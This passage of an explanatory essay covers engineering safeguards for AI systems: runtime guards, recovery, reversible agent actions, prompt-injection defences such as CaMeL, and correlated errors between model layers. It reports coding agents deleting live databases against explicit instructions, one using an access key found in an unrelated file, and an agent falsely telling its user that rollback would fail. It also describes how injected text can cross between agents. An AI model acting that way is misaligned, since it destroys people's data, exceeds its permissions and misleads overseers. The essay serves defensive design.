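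If the guard does use AI, it can have its own sensors or a differently trained perception system. It could also keep a generous distance from every object, without distinguishing between cars, bicycles and people. These differences probably help, but nobody can show that the guard and the component it checks will fail independently, because some scenes are hard for both. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

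They also describe a perception system that continually predicts what its sensors should detect next. It adjusts its local model when the errors are small, but treats a large error as a surprise and analyzes the scene more slowly and carefully. For instance, if a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, the system might infer that a white truck, hard to see against the clouds, is blocking its view, and the car could change lanes as a precaution. The size of the errors is also a running measure of the local model's accuracy.

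Crenshaw tried a related idea in a laboratory where a camera tracked nine cars that sometimes collided. After she rebuilt the vision software on the Simplex pattern, it reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so a car stopped when its position was uncertain. The result is encouraging for a laboratory where stopping is always safe, but 99 per cent would be far too low for a busy street.

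Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of these parts, including the following:

| Guard around the AI | Where the guard gets its information | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | No |
| Check on planned actions | The AI's own local model | No |
| Check on planned actions | A local model built by several different perception systems | Weakly |
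| Conventional backup, such as emergency braking | Its own simple sensors | Yes, if it covers the dangers |
| Check on planned actions plus conventional backup | Different perception systems for the check, simple sensors for the backup | Yes, and the backup has to act less often |

Nobody has yet built a conventional backup that covers every serious danger on an ordinary street, and nobody has found a way to assure the AI perception that would cover the rest. A self-driving car therefore still depends heavily on its AI, so engineers have to work on the model as well as the guards. Waymo's record of far fewer injuries than human drivers shows that perception can be very good in practice, even though nobody can assure it in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

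### The cost of false alarms

A guard that intervenes too often can make a system useless, and sometimes dangerous. Suppose one request in 100,000 at the refund desk is seriously fraudulent, and a guard stops 99 per cent of these but also one honest request in 1,000. The shop would face a fraud about once every ten days, and in that time the guard would stop about 100 honest customers. Staff who have cleared 100 false alarms in a row may well clear the real fraud too. A delayed refund does little harm, but a car that brakes hard for no reason on a fast road may cause a crash.

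Designers can reduce false alarms by making the guard act later, but this leaves less time to recover. ASTM advises them to set an acceptable false alarm rate in advance and write it into the specification. They should also prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth between the AI and the recovery function.

False alarms from separate guards also add up, as with the ten refund checks described earlier. If each of two reactor protection systems caused one needless shutdown every ten years, the plant would have about two in that time.

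The AI also has to take its guard into account. A car's main software may correctly judge that the best manoeuvre is safe but choose a worse one to avoid setting off the emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a cardboard box on the road. The main system recognises the box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer that, like the backup, treated the box as an unknown object could have changed lanes earlier and avoided the sudden stop.

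Engineers can learn from a guard even when it doesn't need to intervene. If a car should keep one metre away from pedestrians, software can record each time the car comes closer. Frequent violations by one car may mean its sensors are dirty, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design.

### What regulators accept

The British nuclear industry's limit on what engineers may claim for any one system, described earlier, already favours simple and independent guards. Regulators are still working out their approach to AI. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint white paper on what developers should consider when building AI systems for nuclear use. Britain's regulator then commissioned a study from the safety consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) identifies much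 the same problems as Bloomfield and Rushby: AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do, people cannot follow how the applications reach decisions, and testing can make up for only part of this.

Adelard recommends that engineers analyse the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. Where the wider system can tolerate unreliable AI, Adelard suggests methods that rely on assuring that system, including automatic monitors that limit what the AI can do. The study is advice to the regulator, not a set of rules. It mostly assumes that models stop learning before they enter service, because engineers would otherwise have to show that every possible change in a model's behaviour was safe. Adelard also notes that many proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to check the output.

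Aviation guidelines have long recommended simple monitors for complex systems on airliners, according to Littlewood and Rushby. But when ASTM wrote its 2021 standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with unverified components such as AI. ASTM offered runtime assurance as a possible route to approval. Its standard requires designers to develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to a level of assurance appropriate to the danger.

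## How can software limit and undo an AI agent's mistakes?

Engineers can limit an AI agent's mistakes by restricting what it can do, and they can undo many of them by delaying final steps and keeping copies of the data. A safeguard on an aircraft has to act before the crash, but a company that finds a wrong entry in its database can often restore the old one. Recovery depends on how soon someone notices the mistake and whether its effects have already spread beyond the company's systems.

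### Why online services stopped aiming for perfection

In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), Patterson, Brown and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed an approach that treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with rather than problems that engineers will one day solve. Operator error was the leading cause of outages in their data from internet sites, and better hardware does not remove it.

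Their argument starts from the standard formula for availability, the share of the time that a service works:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

| | Time to failure | Time to repair | Availability | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0% | About 87 hours |
| Repairs ten times faster | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 99.9% | About 9 hours |
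| Failures ten times rarer | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.9% | About 9 hours |

Cutting repair time from ten hours to one improves availability exactly as much as making failures ten times rarer, and it is often easier. It is also easier to verify. Armando Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), points out that disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which hardly any customer could check, while any team can time a repair that takes hours. Claims about repair time therefore avoid most of the statistical difficulty of demonstrating very low failure rates.

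Fox also argues that short outages do less damage than long ones. In April 2002 the auction site eBay was down for 280 minutes, which made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year, but few people would have noticed any single one. This reasoning doesn't apply to every system. If an aircraft's controls stopped for six minutes a week, its availability would also be about the same, but any one of those outages could cause a crash.

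According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, one further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before, and a customer whose phone works 99 per cent of the time cannot tell a 99.99 per cent service from a 99.999 per cent one. For a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would add about $900 in revenue. If the improvement costs more than that, Google's engineers would spend the money elsewhere.

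### Error budgets, gradual release and rehearsed failures

Teams that don't aim for perfection have to decide how much failure is acceptable, and Google's teams agree on a figure in advance. A service with an availability target of 99.9 per cent over 30 days may be down for about 43 minutes, which is its error budget. Developers may release new versions until outages use up the budget, and then they stop and work on reliability. For services that are never completely down, Google counts failed requests instead of minutes, so a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99 per cent may fail 250 of them.

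With a target of 99 per cent, the refund desk would have a budget of 3,000 wrong decisions in 30 days. A bad update that raised mistakes from 100 a day to 500 would use up half of that budget in three days. The shop can reduce the loss with a canary release, which gives the new version a small share of the work first. Since this update gets 5 per cent of requests wrong instead of 1 per cent, a canary that handles 500 requests a day will make about 25 mistakes instead of five. Staff who review all 500 will see the difference on the first day and can roll back to the previous version.

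The main weakness of an error budget is that it treats all failures alike. Google contrasts an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Google would tolerate some missing pictures, but would consider shutting down the whole service to stop the leak. A shop could budget for some wrongly refused $20 refunds, but it would want a fixed limit on large payments.

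Recovery methods can fail too, so engineers test them by causing failures on purpose. Fox's colleagues built a tool that causes some of a program's calls to the operating system's standard library to fail, and used it to see which applications recovered. They also added an undo function to a mail server, so an administrator could reverse a mistake that would otherwise destroy messages. At the refund desk, staff could plant 20 proposals they know are wrong, cut the agent off from the courier's records for an hour, and restore yesterday's orders to a spare machine. They would learn whether each protection works and how long it takes.

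### Permissions and reversible actions

The first protection against an agent's mistakes is a narrow set of permissions. The refund agent needs to read orders and write proposals. If its access key allows nothing else, it cannot delete an order or email the customer list, whatever it has read or misunderstood, because the database will reject the command.

The second is to separate proposing from authorising. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that a model only propose actions, while something outside the model decides whether they go ahead. Low-risk actions could be automatic, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. (How much a person's approval really adds is a matter for a later section.)

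A delay before the final step gives staff time to undo it. Suppose approved refunds wait H hours before the money leaves, the total is capped at a fixed amount per hour, and staff notice a fault after D hours and cancel everything still waiting. Then

largest loss = hourly cap × (D − H), or nothing if D is less than H

With a cap of $12,000 an hour and a four-hour delay, a fault that staff notice within three hours costs the shop nothing. If they take ten hours to notice it, it costs up to $72,000. A longer delay makes honest customers wait, so detecting faults sooner is the better way to cut the loss.

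Other actions can be reversed only if the software prepares beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share the same systems, splits each tool into three parts. The first saves what is needed to reverse the action, the second carries out the action, and the third restores the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies the database's structure and contents, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM, which handles a task with many steps by preparing a compensating action for each step and running those actions in reverse order if the task fails.

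A permission system that only distinguishes reading from writing is too crude, because some changes are easy to reverse and others are final. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes of reversibility, with rules that account for how the agent uses the tool. They then applied a guard based on these classes to recorded runs. In all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the guard would have held that action for approval. A rule based on reading and writing would have done so in 18. The guard would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The classes are less certain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved with AI assistance matched the researchers' own.

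Few agent designs include any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments, were rarer still.

### Where the comparison with online services fails

An AI agent's mistakes can be harder to notice than a website outage. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund, for example, still sends a polite message and closes the case, so every monitor records a success. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that such plausible failures are among the most serious in AI systems because people come to treat them as normal.

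For an agent, then, most of the time to repair is spent noticing the problem. Suppose an update makes the refund agent refuse 50 more valid requests a day, and staff check a random 200 of its 10,000 daily decisions. They would find about three mistakes a day, up from about two. Staff would need a week or two to tell that increase from chance, and by then the agent would have turned away 350 to 700 customers who were owed money. Rolling back to the old version might take five minutes, but finding and paying those customers would take much longer.

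The other difference is that some actions cannot be undone. *CoAgent* gives payments and external email as examples, and its software holds such an action back until the agents with priority have finished their work. *Parallax* (2026), another design for agents, saves the earlier state before any destructive action, but concedes that this cannot reverse effects on outside systems and recommends human approval for those. A shop that pays the wrong person can ask for the money back, but that requires a second transaction, which may fail. If the shop emails a customer's address to a stranger, it cannot undo the disclosure.

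Websites had the same problems to some extent, since they could send wrong emails and corrupt data unnoticed. But most requests to a website only fetched a page, and a user could try again, whereas an agent's purpose is to change things.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, although Replit stated in its documentation, which The Stack quotes, that a rollback included database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

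The second case, on 24 April 2026, involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into mismatched login details while working in a test copy of the company's system. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

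The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume, and the newest one stored elsewhere was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway did have another copy. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, explains that the company keeps offsite backups in case of fires and hardware failures, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. On the Sunday, Crane announced that he had his data back. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that restoring it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Establishing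 that recovery was possible therefore took almost all of the two days.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction the agent broke | Change nothing during the freeze | Run no destructive commands unless asked |
| Missing protections | Separation of test and live databases | A narrow access key; a delay or confirmation before deletion; a recent backup outside the volume that the customer could use |
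| Source of the recovered data | The platform's rollback function | The host's offsite backups |
| Changes afterwards | Separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan | A 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes final |

Crane and Railway disagree about the access key. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of key, restricted to one workspace or project, but accepts that the process of creating a key did not make clear which kind to choose. Railway already had the 48-hour delay on its website, but the agent sent its command by an older route that lacked it.

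In both cases the main barrier between the agent and the data was a written instruction, and it failed. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that companies have to enforce limits through access keys and deletion procedures. A model that followed its instructions would have prevented both accidents, as a defender of the predictability approach can point out, but neither customer could know beforehand whether the model would follow them. A delay on deletion works without that knowledge, and it also protects against mistakes by tired staff.

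The two recoveries are weaker evidence that tolerance works in general, because data is unusually easy to copy and both deletions were noticed almost immediately. Neither customer had planned his recovery. Lemkin got his data back because he did not believe the agent, and Crane got his back because his host had kept copies for a different purpose. If either had practiced restoring his data beforehand, he would have known what he could recover.

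### Assuming that prompt injection will sometimes succeed

Outsiders can also cause an agent's mistakes. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The refund agent is exposed to this all day because every request contains text written by a stranger.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it. Training a model to prefer its owner's instructions,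 or marking outside text as data, makes prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C thinks full prevention may never be possible.

He advises designing the system on that assumption, with conventional software limiting what the model's output can cause. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to those that person would have. For example, while the refund agent reads a customer's message, it should be able only to look up that customer's orders and request a refund. Staff should log tool use and investigate failed calls, since an attacker usually needs several attempts. They should be wary of filters that block known phrases, and of any product said to stop prompt injection altogether. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he adds, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

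### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build the missing separation around the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes its parts. At the refund desk they would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the shop's instruction but never the customer's message. It writes a short program: find the order, extract the reason and the delivery date from the message, compare them with the policy, propose a refund.
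2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and extracts the reason and the date.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies. One policy might be that the amount of a refund must come from the order database and never from a message.

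Hidden text in the message can change the extracted reason or date, but it cannot add a step to the program, such as emailing the customer list. This protection does not depend on either model recognising an attack.

CaMeL makes an agent considerably less useful for ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed 53.6 per cent of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, according to published results cited in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own run, an undefended agent completed 83.0 per cent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the median task also used almost three times as many tokens with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, adapted CaMeL to the same benchmark and recorded no successful attacks in 629 attempts. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the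 SecureClaw design completed 59.

The loss is smaller with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks in which a central agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write the whole program before seeing any data. The researchers had to give it full descriptions of what every tool returns.

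The benefit also depends on the model. In a second set of tests, with attacks, CaMeL cut the average success rate of the attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, but nearly all of the reduction came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that good training makes CaMeL unnecessary, because attackers who adapted their methods have had some success against every leading model tested. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every attack in AgentDojo by having a model clean up what the tools returned, and the agent still completed 74 per cent of harmless tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. A perfect score on it therefore shows little about how well a defence would stop a determined attacker. CaMeL's advantage is that engineers can explain why whole classes of attack should fail, including attacks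 that nobody has tried.

That explanation has limits. If a customer falsely writes that the parcel never came, only a piece of data has changed, and CaMeL will process it as it would a true claim. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses a harder case, where the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Labels can show where those instructions came from, but not which of them the user would have wanted. In practice, somebody also has to write the policies for each business, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the plans are hard to check before they run because they are written in Python.

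Protection can also disappear when agents work together. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads messages and another that makes payments, each with its own CaMeL. The first includes a customer's words in its request to the second. The second agent's planning model treats that request as a trusted instruction, so the customer's text can now change its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that were each secure alone. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and to keep the labels attached. No attack in their tests succeeded against this version, but the agents' success rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

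## Do extra layers add as much safety as they seem to?

Extra layers usually add safety, but often far less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose the refund desk has two checks, each of which misses one bad refund in 100. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss only one bad refund in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). A third independent check of the same quality would reduce this to one in a million. But real layers often miss the same cases, because they share data, methods or designers, or because some cases are hard for any check.

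### The beta-factor model

When one cause makes several components fail together, engineers speak of a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. If p is the chance that one check misses a bad refund, and β (beta) is the share of its misses that come from a common cause, then

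chance that both miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1/100 and β = 1/10, the first term is 1/1,000 and the second is less than a tenth of that.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

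If the checks share a tenth of their misses, a third check adds almost nothing, and the shop would gain more by finding and removing the cause of the shared misses.

Nuclear engineers estimate such shares from plant records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1 per cent of failure events disable two pumps for the same reason. The share is about 3.5 per cent when the cause lies in the pumps' surroundings, such as heat or debris. Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020.

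Pumps wear out at different times, but every copy of a program has the same design faults. Running two copies of the code that limits refunds would protect the shop against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the code. Some engineers hoped to solve this by having different people write each version.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to one specification, and the system runs them all and follows the majority. Supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data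 whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

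Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment.

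Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained mathematically how programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody. The key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* puts it, is that inputs vary in difficulty. Define an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Its average over all inputs is p, one program's overall chance of failure. For two programs written separately,

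chance that both fail = p² + variance of the difficulty

Suppose 98 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while half of all programs fail on each of the rest. A single program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 200. Multiplying their failure rates, which gives one in 10,000 here, is correct only if every input is equally difficult.

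Voting can even make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programs would fail on an input, a majority of three programs picked at random will fail on it about 65 per cent of the time.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would imply, not that it is useless. Their published counts show that diversity still helped a lot. On average, a program failed in about 700 of the million tests, and two programs picked at random failed together in about 13. A system that failed only when both programs did would have been about 54 times more reliable than a single program. If failures had been independent, it would have been nearly 2,000 times more reliable.

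*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the same specification, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

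When the researchers let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. However, most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting protected poorly against the mistake that many programs shared.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

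The refund desk could have a second AI model review the first one's proposals. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often such a reviewer might repeat the first model's mistakes. They used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

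| | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | If they chose among wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. They also agreed more often if both were accurate, even after the researchers accounted for the other features. On Helm, having the same developer added about two percentage points to agreement, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. Buying the reviewer from a different company therefore helps less than a buyer might expect.

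Random choice is a low standard for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are widely appealing. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. Across 38 models, pairs still shared more errors on average than chance would explain, but the excess was modest, at about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

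Newer models also tend to make mistakes together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The three were right about 92 per cent of the time on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote was wrong in 6.7 per cent of cases, only slightly less often than a single judge. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong in about 2 per cent.

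Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from small models that anyone can download had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide, not how accurate their vote will be, so a layer has to be good as well as different from the others. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but on the same questions the mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting alone.

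Correlations between pairs of layers can also understate the risk that every layer fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. A vote among the 67 models could have been right on at most 94.8 per cent of the problems, because no model answered the rest correctly. Since 17 is a small count, the true rate at which all the models fail together could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

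Some pairs of models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated on 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), while scores within a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini also performed best, so accurate models do not always share their errors. A shop can test whether a particular pair differs but cannot assume it.

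### Pairing a person with an AI

A human reviewer should be a better second layer than another AI model, since people and AI models seem likely to make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI models and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this reasoning to defend imperfect AI. Another team had judged models unsafe for laboratories because the models recognised fewer than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour replies that the important measure is the share of hazards that both the person and the AI miss. If a researcher notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI notices 70 per cent, the projected share missed by both is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the researcher alone.

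This projection assumes independence, although Radpour warns in the same paper that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. The result depends on how many of the AI's misses the researcher also misses:

| Share of the AI's misses that the researcher also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 6% |
| 38% (an error correlation of 0.3) | 11.5% |
| 67% | 20%, no better than the researcher alone |
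| 80% | 24%, worse than the researcher alone |

The last row is possible if the researcher looks less carefully after the AI has reported no hazards. All four rows assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If she ignored half the warnings about hazards she had missed, the first figure would rise from 6 to 13 per cent.

Even so, pairing can bring large gains. Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. That 45 per cent reduction is smaller than the 70 per cent projected for the laboratory, though the tasks differ. At the refund desk, staff approval may add very little if staff only ever click "approve" beneath a confidently worded explanation. They could keep their judgement more independent by deciding a sample of cases before seeing the agent's recommendation.

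### When a safety device causes the accident

Even a layer that detects failures well can create new ones. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices add parts and connections, so they can make such a system more complex and an accident more likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's view than for more optimistic ones.

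Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of Perrow's examples. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had added that piece as a safety feature.

Software can fail in a similar way. Suppose the shop adds a backup agent that takes over whenever the main one does not respond within a minute. If the main agent is only waiting for a slow reply from the bank, both agents may pay the same refund.

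Extra layers can also make people take more risks. Dulac and colleagues write that NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because its joints had a second rubber seal, which failed along with the first. At the shop, two people who check the same refunds may each rely on the other. If each person's miss rate rises from one in 100 to one in ten as a result, the pair does no better than one careful person, missing one in 100 even if their errors are independent.

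Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's case against redundancy. They reject his conclusion that accidents in these systems are inevitable, because it ignores every other way of making a system safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unneeded functions, or shape connectors so that the wrong cable won't fit. These measures often make a system simpler. Engineers can also loosen the coupling, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, since a lifeboat is useful whatever sinks the ship.

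At the refund desk, replacing cash refunds with small vouchers would remove the risk of a huge payment without adding a check, and the few hours' delay before payment loosens the coupling. Dulac and colleagues go further and count protection systems, as well as redundancy, among the least effective and most costly ways of designing for safety. This is too sweeping, given how many pilots the F-16's automatic pull-up system has saved. That system does a job that an unconscious pilot cannot, whereas a duplicate may fail for the same reason as the original.

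### Making layers differ, and measuring whether they do

Layers are most likely to fail separately if they differ in the things that cause failures. On one Lockheed L-1011 airliner, all three engines lost oil pressure because mechanics had left the same small seals off each one. Engines of different designs might have failed the same way, but having a different team work on each engine would probably have prevented the triple failure. The shop should likewise ask what could defeat both of its checks. Even if another company built the reviewer, it may be misled by the same lie as the agent if both read the same customer's message. A check that gets the delivery date from the courier avoids this problem because it doesn't use the message.

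Such a difference in kind can even make a pair of layers better than independent. For two layers of different kinds, A and B, Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes

chance that both fail = (A's failure rate × B's failure rate) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other. For example, a long, emotional story may confuse the agent but has no effect on a program that only compares two sums of money. Littlewood and Rushby's bound also applies to a complex system paired with a simple one, but there the simplicity matters because engineers can plausibly claim that a simple enough system has no faults.

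If both layers have to be AI models, engineers can look for models that generate text differently. Tieman and Markou estimated how much models differ by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. When a compression program can store two texts together in little more space than one, the texts share many patterns. They corrected for how often each character appeared, then compared the results with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The fifth of model pairs whose patterns differed most had about half as many excess shared errors as the fifth that differed least (0.086 compared with 0.167). Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors. The relationship between patterns and errors is too weak to show that any particular pair is safe, but a team could use it to choose which pairs to test.

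The most direct test is to give both layers the same cases with known answers and count how many they both get wrong. Suppose the shop plants 1,000 bad refunds, of which the AI reviewer misses 50 and the staff miss 100. If their misses were independent, about five refunds would get past both. If 20 do, the combined miss rate is 2 per cent, four times the rate expected under independence. The planted cases have to include difficult ones, because easy cases alone would make the layers look more reliable than they are.

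Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose how to combine the votes. When they tried their selection method on eight outside datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time, so knowing about shared errors did not lead to a better voting method. That knowledge would still help a team avoid counting ten similar judges as ten separate pieces of evidence.

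This kind of test works well for layers that often fail together, but confirming that they almost never do takes too many test cases to be easy. To support a claim that the layers fail together at most once in 10,000 refunds, the shop would have to invent and plant 30,000 refunds, by the rule of three, and find no joint miss.

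## Does safety come from the design or from people adapting when it fails?

Safety comes from both. Designers can control only the hazards they find, and people can deal with the others only if the design gives them enough time, information and authority. Safety engineers disagree about which deserves more effort. The dispute has practical consequences for AI because many companies rely on a person to step in, or on the machine to stop, when the model fails.

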